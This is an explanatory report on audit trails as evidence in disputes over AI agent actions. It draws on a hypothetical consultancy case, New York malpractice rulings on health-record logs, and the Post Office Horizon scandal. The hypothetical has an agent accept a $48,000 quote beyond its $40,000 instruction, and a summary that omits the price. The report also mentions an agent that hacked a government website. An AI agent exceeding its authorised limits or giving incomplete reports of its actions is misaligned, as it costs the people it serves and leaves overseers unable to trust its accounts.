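# Audit trails for AI agent actions as evidence in professional liability and contract disputes

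## What an AI agent leaves behind, and what a dispute asks of it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running code, sending messages or making purchases. A consultancy, law firm or accountancy practice can hand an agent work that a junior colleague once did, such as drafting a document, searching a folder or writing to a supplier. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, identifies the ability to act as what sets agents apart from earlier generative AI. It lists traceable identity, auditability and human oversight among ten principles for managing the resulting risks, and adds that the practices behind the ten vary considerably in maturity.

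When an AI agent's work costs somebody money, the parties to the dispute need evidence of what the agent did and on whose authority. Much of that evidence exists only if someone set up software to record it beforehand. This matters particularly to American firms because the White House wants lawsuits, rather than new rules, to keep AI safe, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

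In a hypothetical case, a partner in a consultancy types an instruction to an agent at 14:10, telling it to obtain laboratory tests for a client and spend at most $40,000. The agent passes the job to a second agent that handles suppliers. The second agent searches the project folder, finds an outdated email that puts the testing budget at $50,000, and at 14:16 messages a laboratory to accept its quote of $48,000. The first agent then tells the partner in a summary that testing is arranged and results will follow in three weeks, but omits the price. At 14:31 the partner clicks "approve". A month later the invoice arrives, the client refuses to pay more than $40,000, and someone has to cover the remaining $8,000.

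### One run, step by step

A language model only produces text, and ordinary software around it does the rest. That software assembles the model's input, which includes the user's request, standing instructions from the product's developer, settings the firm chose, and any files. The model's output may include a tool call, which is a single request to outside software, with its parameters. The surrounding software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's next input. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software stops for a person's approval. One agent can also call another, which starts a second run with its own input.

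| Step | In the invented case | Record the step can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Obtain the tests, at most $40,000 | Exact words, time, user account, standing instructions and settings in force |
| Handoff | First agent's message to the second | Full message, and an identifier that links the two runs |
| Retrieval | Folder search returns the outdated email | Search terms, documents returned, their dates and versions |
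| Model output | Text treating $48,000 as within budget | The output, with the model's name and version |
| Tool call | Email accepting the quote | Recipient, wording, time, credentials used |
| Result | Delivery notice, laboratory's reply | The response, plus copies at the mail provider and the laboratory |
| Approval | Partner's click at 14:31 | Who clicked, when, and what was on the screen |

The handoff between the agents is easy to overlook. If the first agent's message included the $40,000 limit, the second agent had two conflicting figures in its input and acted on the wrong one. If the message left the limit out, the second agent had only the wrong figure. Both failures produce the same email accepting $48,000, but they point to different defects and perhaps to different companies.

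Many models write out reasoning before they act. A saved copy proves what the model wrote at the time, but not that the text describes what led to the action. An explanation requested a month later is even weaker evidence, because the model generates it afresh from whatever input it then has. The firm also cannot count on rerunning the task to find out why the model acted, because the same instruction can yield different output, the vendor may have replaced the model, and the folder will have changed.

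### Log, trace and audit trail

A log is a time-stamped list of events that software records as they happen. The consultancy's mail server might record that a message was sent to the laboratory at 14:16, but that entry would not show which agent composed the message or why.

A trace is the linked log of one agent run, from instruction to final result, including model outputs and tool calls. If the trace covers the handoff, an engineer can follow the steps back from the acceptance to the outdated email, and from there to the partner's request. Engineers use traces largely to find faults in software. The laboratory's lawyer would object if the system shortened long documents, deleted old runs or let an administrator edit entries, though these practices may do no harm when the goal is to find faults.

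An audit trail is a record complete and trustworthy enough for an outsider to reconstruct who did what, when and on whose authority. No product setting guarantees one. Even a flawless trace of the $48,000 purchase begins with the partner's instruction. The partner's right to spend the client's money comes from an engagement letter stored in another system. The audit trail for the purchase would have to link the trace to that letter, the login records and an approval record, which shows who approved an action, when, and what was on the screen at that moment.

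### The questions a dispute would raise

The partner typed the instruction, but other people had shaped what it would lead to. Brinsa (2026), a consultant, distinguishes three roles in the commentary *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*. The developer sets the product's default behaviour and decides whether it asks for confirmation, the deployer supplies credentials and transaction limits, and the user makes the immediate request. Here someone at the developer let a purchase go out before any approval, and someone at the consultancy gave the second agent a mailbox but no spending cap.

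The agent's authority can therefore be measured by its instruction or by its access. The partner's instruction allowed it to spend $40,000, but its access let it accept a quote of any size. Brinsa argues that access usually determines how much damage is possible. To establish authority, an investigator would need the instruction and a record of the permissions in force at 14:16, because an administrator may have changed the permissions since then.

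The agent "saw" only what the software put into the model's input. A copy of the project folder made after the invoice arrived cannot prove what that input was. The copy may well contain a later email with the correct budget, but the consultancy would still have to find out whether the search returned it. The agent's actions are often easier to prove, because the laboratory has its own copy of the acceptance.

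The remaining question is who approved what. The consultancy's system may hold an entry reading "approved, 14:31" beside the purchase. The partner will answer that the approval covered a summary with no price in it. Without a copy of the screen shown at approval, the entry supports both accounts equally.

### Why people and firms answer for the agent

Software is not a legal person and cannot be sued for damages, so a court that finds liability must place it on a person or a firm. Lavy, Munden and colleagues work through the consequences for unintended harm in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body. The statement does not bind courts, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes, though judges are likely to consult it.

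One of its conclusions is that vicarious liability, which often makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong without any fault of its own, does not extend to AI agents. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the drafters reason that vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable in the first place, and an AI tool is not a legal person. The client in the invented case therefore cannot win just by arguing that the agent was careless. It has to show that the consultancy broke its contract or was careless, or that someone working for the consultancy was careless. An exception applies to duties that the law does not let anyone delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. The party that owes such a duty is likely to be liable even if it used AI without negligence.

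An analysis for the California Legislature warned that defendants might try to avoid liability by arguing that an AI system acted independently. Section 1714.46, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, now bars anyone who developed, modified or used AI from defending a claim on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under the same section, defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, and a trace can be relevant to all three.

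Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, made a similar argument at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Asked about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website, he said he would resist "anthropomorphizing" such tools. Companies had announced that their agents broke loose, Ferguson said, but the audit trails would show that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it." He said the person who wields a hammer should suffer the consequences (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*).

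Ferguson named no particular audit trail in that answer, and others describe the facts differently. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) writes that no human at OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading developer directed or suggested that agents hack anyone. The two accounts differ less than they seem to. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, Ferguson had in mind developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that then result in hacks. A developer can order a hacking test without ordering an attack on a stranger's computers, just as the partner ordered laboratory tests without ordering a $48,000 purchase. In both cases, a log can establish the wording of the order, but whether the act fell within the order is a matter of interpretation. Because a tool that exceeds its instructions still has an owner, Ferguson's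 conclusion about responsibility does not depend on that interpretation.

Brinsa points out that no rule, statute or court holding backs Ferguson's view. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, nonetheless reads the remarks as a de facto federal standard that will require companies to keep unalterable logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced. That is a commentator's prediction, but the consultancy would want the same records on file.

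Records come closer to deciding liability itself when it depends on what a person knew. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, prosecutors must prove that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not use that statute, as it stands, for the agent hacks. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, replied in effect that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim ignorance. The same argument applies to civil claims that depend on foreseeability. If the consultancy's own logs show three earlier purchases above the limit, the fourth was foreseeable.

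A firm that keeps few records of what its agents do loses evidence it would need to show that it set a limit, tested the product and checked the result. Firms may still decide to record less, because records can also be used against them. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, observe that AI companies' candid warnings give plaintiffs evidence that harm was foreseeable, and they expect company lawyers to push for less candour.

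### What the record can decide

If the consultancy promised its client a fixed ceiling of $40,000, the client needs little from the trace because the engagement letter and the invoice are enough evidence. Most of the remaining arguments depend on what happened during the run.

The first issue is authority. Electronic contract law determines whether the acceptance email binds the consultancy to the laboratory, but the firm and its client can also argue over whether the partner's click adopted the higher price afterwards. Under settled common law, a person who adopts a human agent's unauthorised act is generally bound only if they knew the material facts. A court might reason the same way about software, even though software is not legally an agent. If it did, what the screen showed at 14:31 would matter more than the click, because the price is plainly a material fact.

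Under English law, professionals breach their duty if they fail to use reasonable skill and care, and this applies to their use of AI as to everything else. Whittaker, a member of the statement's expert group, lists examples of negligence in the summary *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, including choosing an unsuitable model, skipping due diligence, and failing to test or validate outputs. A professional may also be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have used it, so a firm cannot entirely avoid the problem by avoiding agents. The consultancy would want to produce its tests of the purchasing agent and some evidence that a person opened the quote. An approval given three seconds after the agent's summary would suggest that nobody had checked anything.

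Causation depends on the order of events. The usual English test asks whether the loss would have happened but for the breach. The acceptance went out at 14:16. If the laboratory's terms allowed no cancellation, a summary with the price in it would have reached the partner too late, so omitting the price caused no loss. If the terms allowed free cancellation for a day, the omission may have cost the full $8,000. The consultancy could also argue that no laboratory would have done the work for $40,000. Any other quotes in the trace could be used to test that claim. Where several breaches combine and none was necessary or sufficient alone, according to the English statement, there is no reason in principle why a court could not ask instead whether each "materially contributed" to the damage.

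Once the consultancy has paid, it may try to recover the money from the software's developer. Whittaker writes that contract will generally govern that claim and that parties are free to limit liability, so the developer's terms may settle the matter before anyone examines a trace. If they do not, the handoff message becomes the main evidence. If it shows that the product dropped the spending limit between two agents, the developer appears to be at fault. If the limit arrived intact, but alongside an email the consultancy should have archived, both may share the blame. A claimant's own carelessness can also reduce the award. The English statement gives the example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it leads through avoidable hazards. The partner did not know the price, so to argue carelessness the developer would have to show that one more click would have revealed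 it.

### Client, auditor and court

The client in the invented case wants a short account of what the consultancy bought, at what price, and who checked it. The client should be able to understand the account without an engineer, and wants it while someone can still cancel the order. A full trace of several hundred steps would be a poor substitute and might expose other clients' documents.

An auditor asks more about the system than about the $8,000, including whether the spending limit held across all of the year's purchases and whether the logs include failed runs. To answer these questions, the auditor needs records in a consistent form, a way to detect missing entries, and access that does not depend on the people whose work is under review.

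A court examines one event in great detail, often years later, and the opposing party has every reason to attack the evidence. The court needs the original material rather than a summary, and a party that offers a trace may have to show that the trace is what they claim it is. The court also depends on the parties to have kept the records and to hand them over in discovery. A civil court decides on the balance of probabilities, so it does not need certainty. It can fill gaps with testimony from the partner, the laboratory's staff and the engineers who built the product, but the agent cannot testify about why it accepted the quote.

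## Hospital audit trails in malpractice suits

American hospitals have logged their staff's work for about two decades. The electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts, adds a log entry when somebody opens or changes part of a chart. New York judges have been ruling for more than ten years on when a patient may see the log. Malpractice suits raise much the same questions as the consultancy's $48,000 purchase: what the professional had looked at before deciding, and whether anyone changed the record afterwards.

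### What a health record logs

A basic audit trail entry lists the time, the user, the patient's record number, the action and the computer. In a sample from Rule, Chiang and Hribar's *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity* (2020), a user called SMITHJANE edits a section of a note at 13:04:35, leaves the note pending two seconds later and signs it at 13:04:42, all from one machine. *Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation* reports that in software from Epic, a large vendor, each click that displays or modifies patient data creates an entry.

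Clinicians do not normally see audit trail entries. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* (Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues, 2025) notes that hospitals do not routinely print them when they send a chart elsewhere. A patient's lawyer therefore has to ask for them separately.

The main federal requirement comes from HIPAA, the US health-privacy statute. Since 2005, its Security Rule has required healthcare organisations to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding electronic patient information. The rule does not specify which data fields to record or how long to keep them. Regulations of 2014 tied certified health-record software to ASTM E2147, a technical standard for audit logs. As a result, Rule and colleagues write, virtually all American systems now record at least who opened which patient's record, when, and what they did there.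 New York separately requires hospitals to keep audit trails.

Beyond that minimum, vendors differ in what they log, how much detail they include and what names they use. One compliant hospital can reproduce every earlier version of a note, while another can show only that somebody edited it.

### A note signed too early

In *How to Keep the Chart From Becoming the Plaintiff's Best Witness* (2026), Davenport, a retired family physician and trial lawyer, gives an example of a log undermining a defence. A middle-aged patient saw his doctor about atypical chest pain. The chart contained a focused history, a physical examination, a normal electrocardiogram and a referral for a treadmill test. The patient had a heart attack before the test, survived with a weakened heart, and sued. The defence's expert witness supported the care described in the chart. Then the patient's lawyer subpoenaed the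 metadata, which showed that the doctor had entered and signed the entire visit note while the patient was still at the nursing station having his vital signs taken.

The signed note contained findings from an examination that had not begun, which gives jurors who learn of it a reason to doubt everything else in the chart. Davenport warns that once jurors doubt a doctor's honesty or care, they may view even a defensible decision in a bad light. The timestamps do not prove that the doctor skipped the examination, because doctors often prepare notes in advance and this one may have later found just what the note described.

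Lawyers can also agree on when a note was written but argue about why it was written then. Tewfik and colleagues give the example of a doctor who writes up a critical incident hours late. The defence would argue that the doctor was busy caring for the patient, and the plaintiff would argue that the doctor wanted time to word the note carefully.

### When a patient may see the trail

The Supreme Court, Monroe County, a trial court despite its name, decided *Gilbert v Highland Hosp* in 2016. Cynthia Gilbert had gone to an emergency department with severe abdominal pain and a history of bowel obstructions. The hospital discharged her after five or six hours with a diagnosis of constipation, and she died the next day of a twisted intestine. Her estate alleged that no medical doctor had evaluated her, and the chart did not show whether the attending physician had reviewed her records and care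 plan before she left. The estate asked for the audit trail.

The hospital replied that the trail would show only the physician's computer use, not everything the physician had done. Justice Daniel Doyle agreed but did not think this justified withholding the trail, because the estate's lawyer could use the entries to question the physician. The hospital also argued that nobody had challenged the chart's authenticity. Doyle drew on an earlier federal decision to answer that metadata can matter both when someone doubts a document and when the case depends on "who received what information and when". Gilbert's case did depend on this, and Doyle gave the hospital 30 days to produce the trail.

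In *Vargas v Lee* (2019), which reached the Appellate Division, Second Department, Jose Vargas had foot surgery at Wyckoff Heights Medical Center on 1 May 2012, developed gangrene and lost his leg below the knee. He requested the audit trail for the 17 days from the day of the operation to 17 May. The trial judge refused in 2015 because Vargas had not shown good cause. His lawyers tried again with evidence that the hospital had withheld part of his file. Wyckoff then produced more than 1,400 pages and called the request for the trail duplicative and burdensome, and the judge refused a second time.

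The appeal court reversed that decision. Its main reasons, reproduced in the New York Appellate Digest's *Audit Trail, i.e., Metadata Showing Who Accessed Plaintiff’s Medical Records*, were that the trail was likely to yield information about Vargas's care after surgery and that his lawyers needed it to check that the chart they had eventually received was complete and unaltered. The court also noted that the request covered a short period.

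Judges in Manhattan apply a stricter test, under which a patient must show "beyond mere conjecture" that the audit trail holds relevant information that the chart and witnesses cannot supply. In *Wong v Kaley* (Supreme Court, New York County, 2025), the chart recorded that doctors had advised a patient to consider radiation therapy, but the plaintiffs did not remember this. Justice John Kelley held that a failure to remember was not enough to obtain the trail. He told the plaintiffs to question the doctors first, and then, for up to three hours, someone who understood the hospital's record system. Eight months later, the same judge ordered production in *Banker v Scherl* (2025), where the plaintiffs had listed gaps and conflicting dates and pointed to a scan report that described Sean Banker, a man, as a woman.

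This test is circular because the best evidence that someone altered a chart is often the audit trail itself. Lawyers can avoid this problem through depositions, in which they question witnesses under oath before trial, but this can be slow.

### *Harms v Lewis*: the trails that were said to be gone

Florence Harms, the executor of Robert Harms's estate, sued TLC Health Network and Lake Shore Health Care Center for malpractice and wrongful death. When they did not produce the audit trails, she asked the trial court to compel production or impose the severe sanction of striking their answer to her claim. Representatives of the defendants said in affidavits, in essence, that the trails were no longer available. The court dismissed her motion in April 2021.

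The plaintiff in *Harms v TLC Health Network* (2023) appealed and lost. The Appellate Division, Fourth Department, found that she had only speculated that the audit trails would add anything relevant to what she already had. The defendants had given her a chart that showed much of the information she sought, including alterations, and had reasonably explained why some of the rest was no longer available. She also had not shown the bad faith that would justify striking their answer.

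While that appeal was pending, her lawyers questioned several of the defendants' representatives under oath, including some who had signed the affidavits. Their answers contradicted central points in the affidavits and suggested that some of the missing information might still exist. The representatives also did not fully know the defendants' retention practices.

Harms filed a second motion in the trial court. This time she asked for the audit trails in the defendants' data storage system, their policies on preserving records and trails, information on how the trails had been produced, and witnesses who knew the subject. The trial court granted the motion in May 2025. The defendants objected that the appeal court had already ruled on the matter, but the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, unanimously rejected that argument on 24 April 2026 in *Harms v Lewis* (2026). It explained that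 the earlier ruling had rested on the evidence then available, including the affidavits. A patient can obtain an audit trail by raising "legitimate questions" about whether a defendant withheld or altered part of the chart, and Harms had now done so.

The judges did not find that anyone had lied or that the trails had survived. The people who signed the affidavits may not have known how the system stored its data. Even so, five years passed between the first refusal and the ruling that the defendants must produce what they had. A health-law handbook quoted in *Gilbert* stated that an audit trail "cannot be erased", but that is little help to a plaintiff if the hospital's own witnesses cannot explain where the trail is. The order for policies and knowledgeable witnesses may therefore prove as useful to Harms as the order for the data. A firm that uses AI agents should expect similar questions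 about its traces, and anyone who swears that old traces are gone should first ask the people who run the storage.

### When the software vendor holds the log

A small medical practice might not hold its own audit trail. In *Peck v Chung* (2026), another of Justice Kelley's decisions in New York County, Dr Susie Chung licensed her record software from CureMD. Under the licence, she kept the health information she entered, but CureMD owned the files and data its programs provided. She said she had tried and failed to get the audit material from CureMD in December 2024 and January 2025.

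Chung's lawyers eventually obtained three files from the company and gave them to the patient, Robert Peck, as PDFs in May 2025. One was 192 pages of apparently random characters. According to Peck's side, timestamps were missing or replaced by the word "NULL". Chung testified that she had corrected only typos and dates in the chart. Peck's expert, Saira Pasha, found that the log of the whole chart showed two new diagnoses and 153 updates between 1 and 16 June 2023, while the log of individual notes showed none of them. Pasha also found from the PDFs' metadata that a paralegal at Chung's law firm had created them, and concluded that someone had deliberately manipulated or mishandled the reports.

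The paralegal explained that CureMD had sent two spreadsheets and a compressed archive, and that she had converted all three files to PDF because she had no program that could open the archive. She said she had altered nothing. Kelley made no finding of tampering. He ordered Chung's side to forward the files in the formats CureMD had used and to help Peck get the rest from the company. He could not order CureMD to let Pasha inspect its computers, because nobody had formally brought the company into the case. But a subpoena issued a week earlier required CureMD to supply exact times, user identities, revision histories and the entries behind the 153 updates, at Peck's expense.

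A careless conversion to PDF started a dispute over spoliation and may also have removed the details needed to resolve it. Customers of AI agents often depend on a vendor for their traces in the same way. A contract that let them export the traces in the original format would put them in a better position than Chung, whichever test a federal court used to decide who controls the traces.

### How well the logs match the work

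Researchers have compared health-record logs with what clinicians actually did, mostly to measure workload. Rule and colleagues reviewed 85 studies that used the logs to examine clinical activity. Only 19 had checked their results, nine of them by direct observation. Where studies reported accuracy, estimates of the time a clinician spent in the record during a visit ranged from 43% too high to 33% too low. Estimates of appointment length were more accurate, with errors of 4%, 14% and 29% in three comparisons. In one study that sorted log entries into broader activities, such as reviewing a chart, observation showed that 5.9% were in the wrong category.

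*Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Yan, Husby and colleagues, 2022) found a closer match at Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group. Observers timed 101 visits to nine doctors in three clinics, and the log-based measures differed from the observed times by less than 0.8 minutes. But the researchers had used the same observations to adjust their method. They also had to estimate when the doctor entered and left the room, because the computer records neither event (they call such gaps "black holes").

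*Accuracy of Physician Electronic Health Record Usage Analytics using Clinical Test Cases* reports a controlled test of a Toronto psychiatric hospital's software. A research assistant worked through ten scripted sessions over three days with a screen recorder running, and the recorded timings differed from the vendor's figures by between 9% and 60%. Some of the discrepancies came from the vendor's definitions, such as counting a patient as "seen" only if the user completed a particular action. The article cites an earlier comparison with screen recordings in which a minute of log time corresponded to 0.95 minutes of observed use, with a correlation of 0.98. It also cites observations in eye clinics, where 17 to 24% of the estimates were more than five minutes off. Estimates that are nearly right on average can still be far off for a single visit, which matters because a malpractice suit is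 usually about one patient's care.

Most of these errors arise when someone calculates a duration from separate entries. They cast less doubt on the claim that a particular account opened a particular page at 13:05. A lawyer who argues from the log that a doctor spent only 90 seconds on a chart is relying on the weaker evidence, and should have to explain how the software treats pauses. One widely used measure stops counting after five seconds without activity, according to *Comparison of Work Patterns Between Physicians and Advanced Practice Practitioners*. A doctor who reads a long report without touching the computer could appear to have spent almost no time on it.

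### Opening a page and reading it

In the sample log from Rule and colleagues, a user called DOEJOHN opens one note at 13:05:02 and another two seconds later. The log records a view of each, though DOEJOHN can hardly have read the first unless both notes stayed on the screen. An entry proves that an account accessed a page, but not that the account's owner read it, understood it or connected it with the patient's symptoms.

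The absence of an entry is often stronger evidence. If a doctor's account never opened a laboratory report, the doctor probably did not read it there, though a colleague may have phoned with the result. In an emergency department, the doctor may also have seen the result on the trackboard, a shared display of results and pending work for several patients. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians* points out that the activity log cannot measure time spent on that display.

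Failing to open a page is not automatically negligent either. *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic* (Chen, Hribar and colleagues, 2021) examined the logs of 9,775 follow-up visits to an eye clinic and found that ophthalmologists opened a median of one earlier note per visit. On average, they opened 2.6% of the notes available. This was ordinary practice in that clinic, though a plaintiff's lawyer could make the figure sound damning. Tewfik and colleagues find no statute or precedent that settles how much of a large electronic record a clinician must review.

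Eye tracking can show which parts of a record a clinician read fully and which they overlooked, according to *Clinicians’ Visual Attention During Suicide Screening Encounters*. But few professionals would accept this surveillance at work, and looking at a passage does not prove that someone understood it. A correction or a question about the draft would be better evidence that a person reviewed an agent's work before approving it, because either is hard to produce without reading the draft.

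### When software drafts the note

AI scribes record a consultation, transcribe it and use a language model to draft the visit note. The clinician is supposed to correct the draft and sign it. This process creates a recording, a transcript and a draft before the note is signed. How long each is kept depends on the product, the hospital's settings and its contract with the vendor.

Chart metadata usually identify an author by login. If an AI tool's draft enters the chart through the doctor's account, the log may attribute the tool's sentences to the doctor. If the note then reports a normal heart examination that never took place, a court could use the original draft to see whether the tool invented the finding or the doctor added it. The court could also compare the note with a recording of the visit, though a silent examination would leave little trace in the audio. If the hospital has deleted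 both, the court is left with the signed note and the doctor's memory. Hospitals have a serious reason to delete recordings, which contain patients' most private conversations, but deleting them removes the best check on the draft.

In November 2025 a patient brought a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, alleging that it had used an AI tool to record his appointment without his consent. According to the complaint, his chart contained a statement that he had been told of the recording and had agreed to it. The claim is about privacy rather than malpractice, but it raises the question of who or what wrote that statement. A saved draft with its edit history could show whether the tool generated it, a template inserted it, or a member of staff typed it. The recording could show whether anyone asked for consent, unless that conversation took place before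 the recording began.

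## The Post Office Horizon case: when the system's own record was wrong

Subpostmasters, who are self-employed and work under contract to the Post Office, run most British post offices. From 2000 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu operated for the Post Office. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud, false accounting and similar offences using evidence from Horizon. Much of that evidence was false because the system was faulty. The Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, secured over 700 of the convictions between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

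Dr Chung, in the New York case, struggled to get a complete log from her own software vendor. Subpostmasters were in a worse position because the vendor's customer was the Post Office, their opponent.

### How a shortfall became a debt

Horizon recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash at a branch. At the start of each trading period of four or five weeks, the branch's cash and stock had to match the system's figures. Horizon then used the period's transactions to calculate what the branch should have at the end. Suppose a branch began with £20,000 in cash, took in £5,000 and paid out £8,000, leaving £17,000. If the software counted the £5,000 twice, the screen would show £22,000, and the subpostmaster would seem to have lost £5,000 even though no money was missing.

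The standard contract made subpostmasters responsible for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and for losses caused by their assistants, but not for losses caused by faults in the software. But the Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust and that the shortfalls came from subpostmasters' carelessness, fault or crime. A subpostmaster with an unexplained shortfall could pay it from personal funds or "settle centrally", which moved the sum to an account with the Post Office.

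Lee Castleton, who ran the Marine Drive branch in Bridlington, refused to pay for shortfalls that appeared in early 2004, and the Post Office sued him. Castleton represented himself, blamed Horizon and lost. In 2007 the High Court ordered him to pay about £26,000, plus the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000. The case was an ordinary civil claim over money owed under a contract, like the consultancy's dispute over $8,000.

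### Changing the accounts from outside the branch

Alan Bates and more than 500 other subpostmasters later sued the Post Office together. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) dealt with 15 agreed questions about the system. The judge found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts many times, and that Horizon did not alert subpostmasters to the bugs. He called the version used until 2010 "not remotely robust".

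Several of the questions concerned whether anyone could alter a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years. Fraser found that Fujitsu could insert, edit and delete transaction data, apply fixes that affected the accounts, and rebuild a branch's data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that support staff could insert a transaction so that it appeared to come from the branch's own counter. A senior Fujitsu witness first disputed this but later accepted that it was possible.

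The finding undermines an inference on which the Post Office's cases depended. A subpostmaster's user ID on an entry was strong evidence of who had acted only if nobody outside the branch could create an entry under that ID. Because Fujitsu's staff could, the Post Office needed separate evidence that they had not done so. The finding does not mean that Fujitsu's staff caused most of the shortfalls, and many of their changes were attempts to repair errors.

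Horizon could also act under a person's name without an engineer's involvement. In October 2012 its data appeared to show that the subpostmaster at Lepton, in Yorkshire, had reversed a customer's £76.09 telephone bill payment. He denied it. Helen Rose, a Post Office analyst, investigated and learned from Fujitsu that the system had made the reversal itself while recovering from a failed connection. Fujitsu's raw logs showed this, but the standard extracts did not. Rose warned that such data could mislead people in a prosecution. The remedy is a log that separates the person's actions from the software's, as it is when an AI scribe's draft is filed under a doctor's login.

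### Audit Record Queries

Fujitsu did keep a fuller record. In *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*, Patterson (2023) told the public inquiry into the scandal that the 1999 contract required an audit trail of "all Transactions and Events", secure enough that nobody could alter or delete it. To get data from it, the Post Office sent Fujitsu an Audit Record Query, or ARQ.

The contract thus gave the Post Office the right to make requests, so a subpostmaster who suspected the software had to persuade the Post Office, which was demanding the money, to make one. Fujitsu also charged for ARQs under the contract, and Fraser notes a dispute over whether the charges discouraged the Post Office from using them. Patterson reports that Fujitsu has found about 2,400 requests from November 2002 onwards.

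The Post Office made two requests, in October and November 2005, for data about Castleton's branch from the first three months of 2004. Under the procedure at the time, a Fujitsu analyst extracted files from the archive, rebuilt the branch's messages from them, and used a query tool to select certain fields, normally including the user ID, counter position, time, type of transaction, product, quantity and value. The analyst exported the selection to a spreadsheet, copied it to a CD and posted the CD to the Post Office's casework manager. Fujitsu apparently did not see what the Post Office then passed on to Castleton.

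An ARQ spreadsheet could therefore be an accurate extract and still leave out the field that mattered, as at Lepton. The Post Office could ask for other fields, but it had to know which ones to request. It asked Fujitsu to comment on any of Castleton's helpdesk calls that might indicate a fault. When the inquiry asked Fujitsu whether ARQ data would have let a subpostmaster tell whether Horizon was working properly, Patterson replied that the company could not confirm that the data was sufficient on its own.

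Evidence at the *Bates* trial showed that Post Office staff usually decided disputes over discrepancies from management-information systems, which held only part of the audit data. Those systems were convenient for routine work, but relying on them meant that a subpostmaster could pay a disputed sum before anyone had looked at the fuller record.

By the time of the inquiry, nobody could repeat the extraction for Castleton. Fujitsu had kept audit data for only 18 months until January 2004, when the period rose to seven years. It stopped routine deletion in 2014, so its archive now goes back to about June 2007. A search for other copies found a CD with the raw messages from Marine Drive for 12 March to 2 April 2004, but this did not cover 2 February, the date the inquiry had asked about.

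### Gaps in a trail that nobody could alter

In May 2001, while trying to answer one of the first ARQs, Fujitsu discovered that it could not read the archive's data for six days in August 2000. The tape copies held at two data centres, in Bootle and Wigan, were both corrupt. A courier then lost the Wigan tape on its way to be examined. Fujitsu eventually found most of the missing data on other backups, which reduced the gap to less than a day.

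The system had a safeguard against alteration. When it wrote data to tape, it calculated a checksum, a short value that changes if the data change, and stored it in a separate database. When it retrieved the data, it recalculated the checksum and compared the two values. This could expose a change made in storage, but it could not recover an unreadable tape or show that a transaction was genuine when it reached the archive. If an engineer inserted a false entry before archiving, the checksum would still match.

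In September 2001 Fujitsu told the Post Office that it could not know whether data was recoverable until it tried to recover it. It also admitted that it had delayed reporting the gap, partly to avoid "raising undue concern". Keith Baines, the Post Office's head of commercial matters, wrote in February 2002 that the loss compromised the Post Office's ability to assure the financial integrity of its business. The two companies settled that year for £150,000. The Post Office therefore had reason to doubt that the audit trail was complete while it was prosecuting people on Horizon evidence, although a missing day of data from 2000 revealed little about any particular branch's shortfall.

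Mistakes during extraction could do more direct harm. Fujitsu discovered that its staff had left data out of three ARQ responses for a branch in Forest Gate, London, and one for a branch in Urmston, near Manchester. In the Forest Gate case, an analyst had already said in a witness statement that the extracted information appeared exactly as in the archive, though it could be filtered, and that none of the branch's 13 helpdesk calls concerned a fault that would have affected the data's integrity. Patterson also lists duplicate transactions and historic gaps among the incidents that may have affected ARQ data. Fujitsu has not been able to check every response it gave.

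### Who controlled the record

The claimants in *Bates* won largely with Fujitsu's own documents. These included thousands of internal fault reports and entries from its Known Error Log, which listed known problems and workarounds. The Post Office had at first resisted disclosing the log. Horizon is therefore a poor argument for keeping fewer records. Fujitsu's engineers had recorded many of the faults as they found them, but the people accused of causing the shortfalls could not read those records.

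The case supports the narrower conclusion that an audit trail proves little against an outsider if the party relying on it and its supplier control the only copy, can change entries unseen, and decide who may read them. Each of these powers made the others harder to detect. A subpostmaster with the full data might have spotted an inserted transaction, and an independent copy would have made it possible to look for one later.

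The consultancy from the first section would be in a better position, because the laboratory has its own copy of the acceptance email. But only the consultancy and the agent's vendor might hold the search results, the handoff message and the approval screen. If their administrators can edit those entries, the client has reason to ask who has edited them, and the answer should come from a log that those administrators cannot edit.

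### The presumption that the computer worked

A change in English law made Horizon evidence easier to use. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred computer-produced statements from criminal trials unless the party relying on them showed that there were no reasonable grounds to suspect that improper use had made them inaccurate, and that either the computer had been "operating properly" or any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999.

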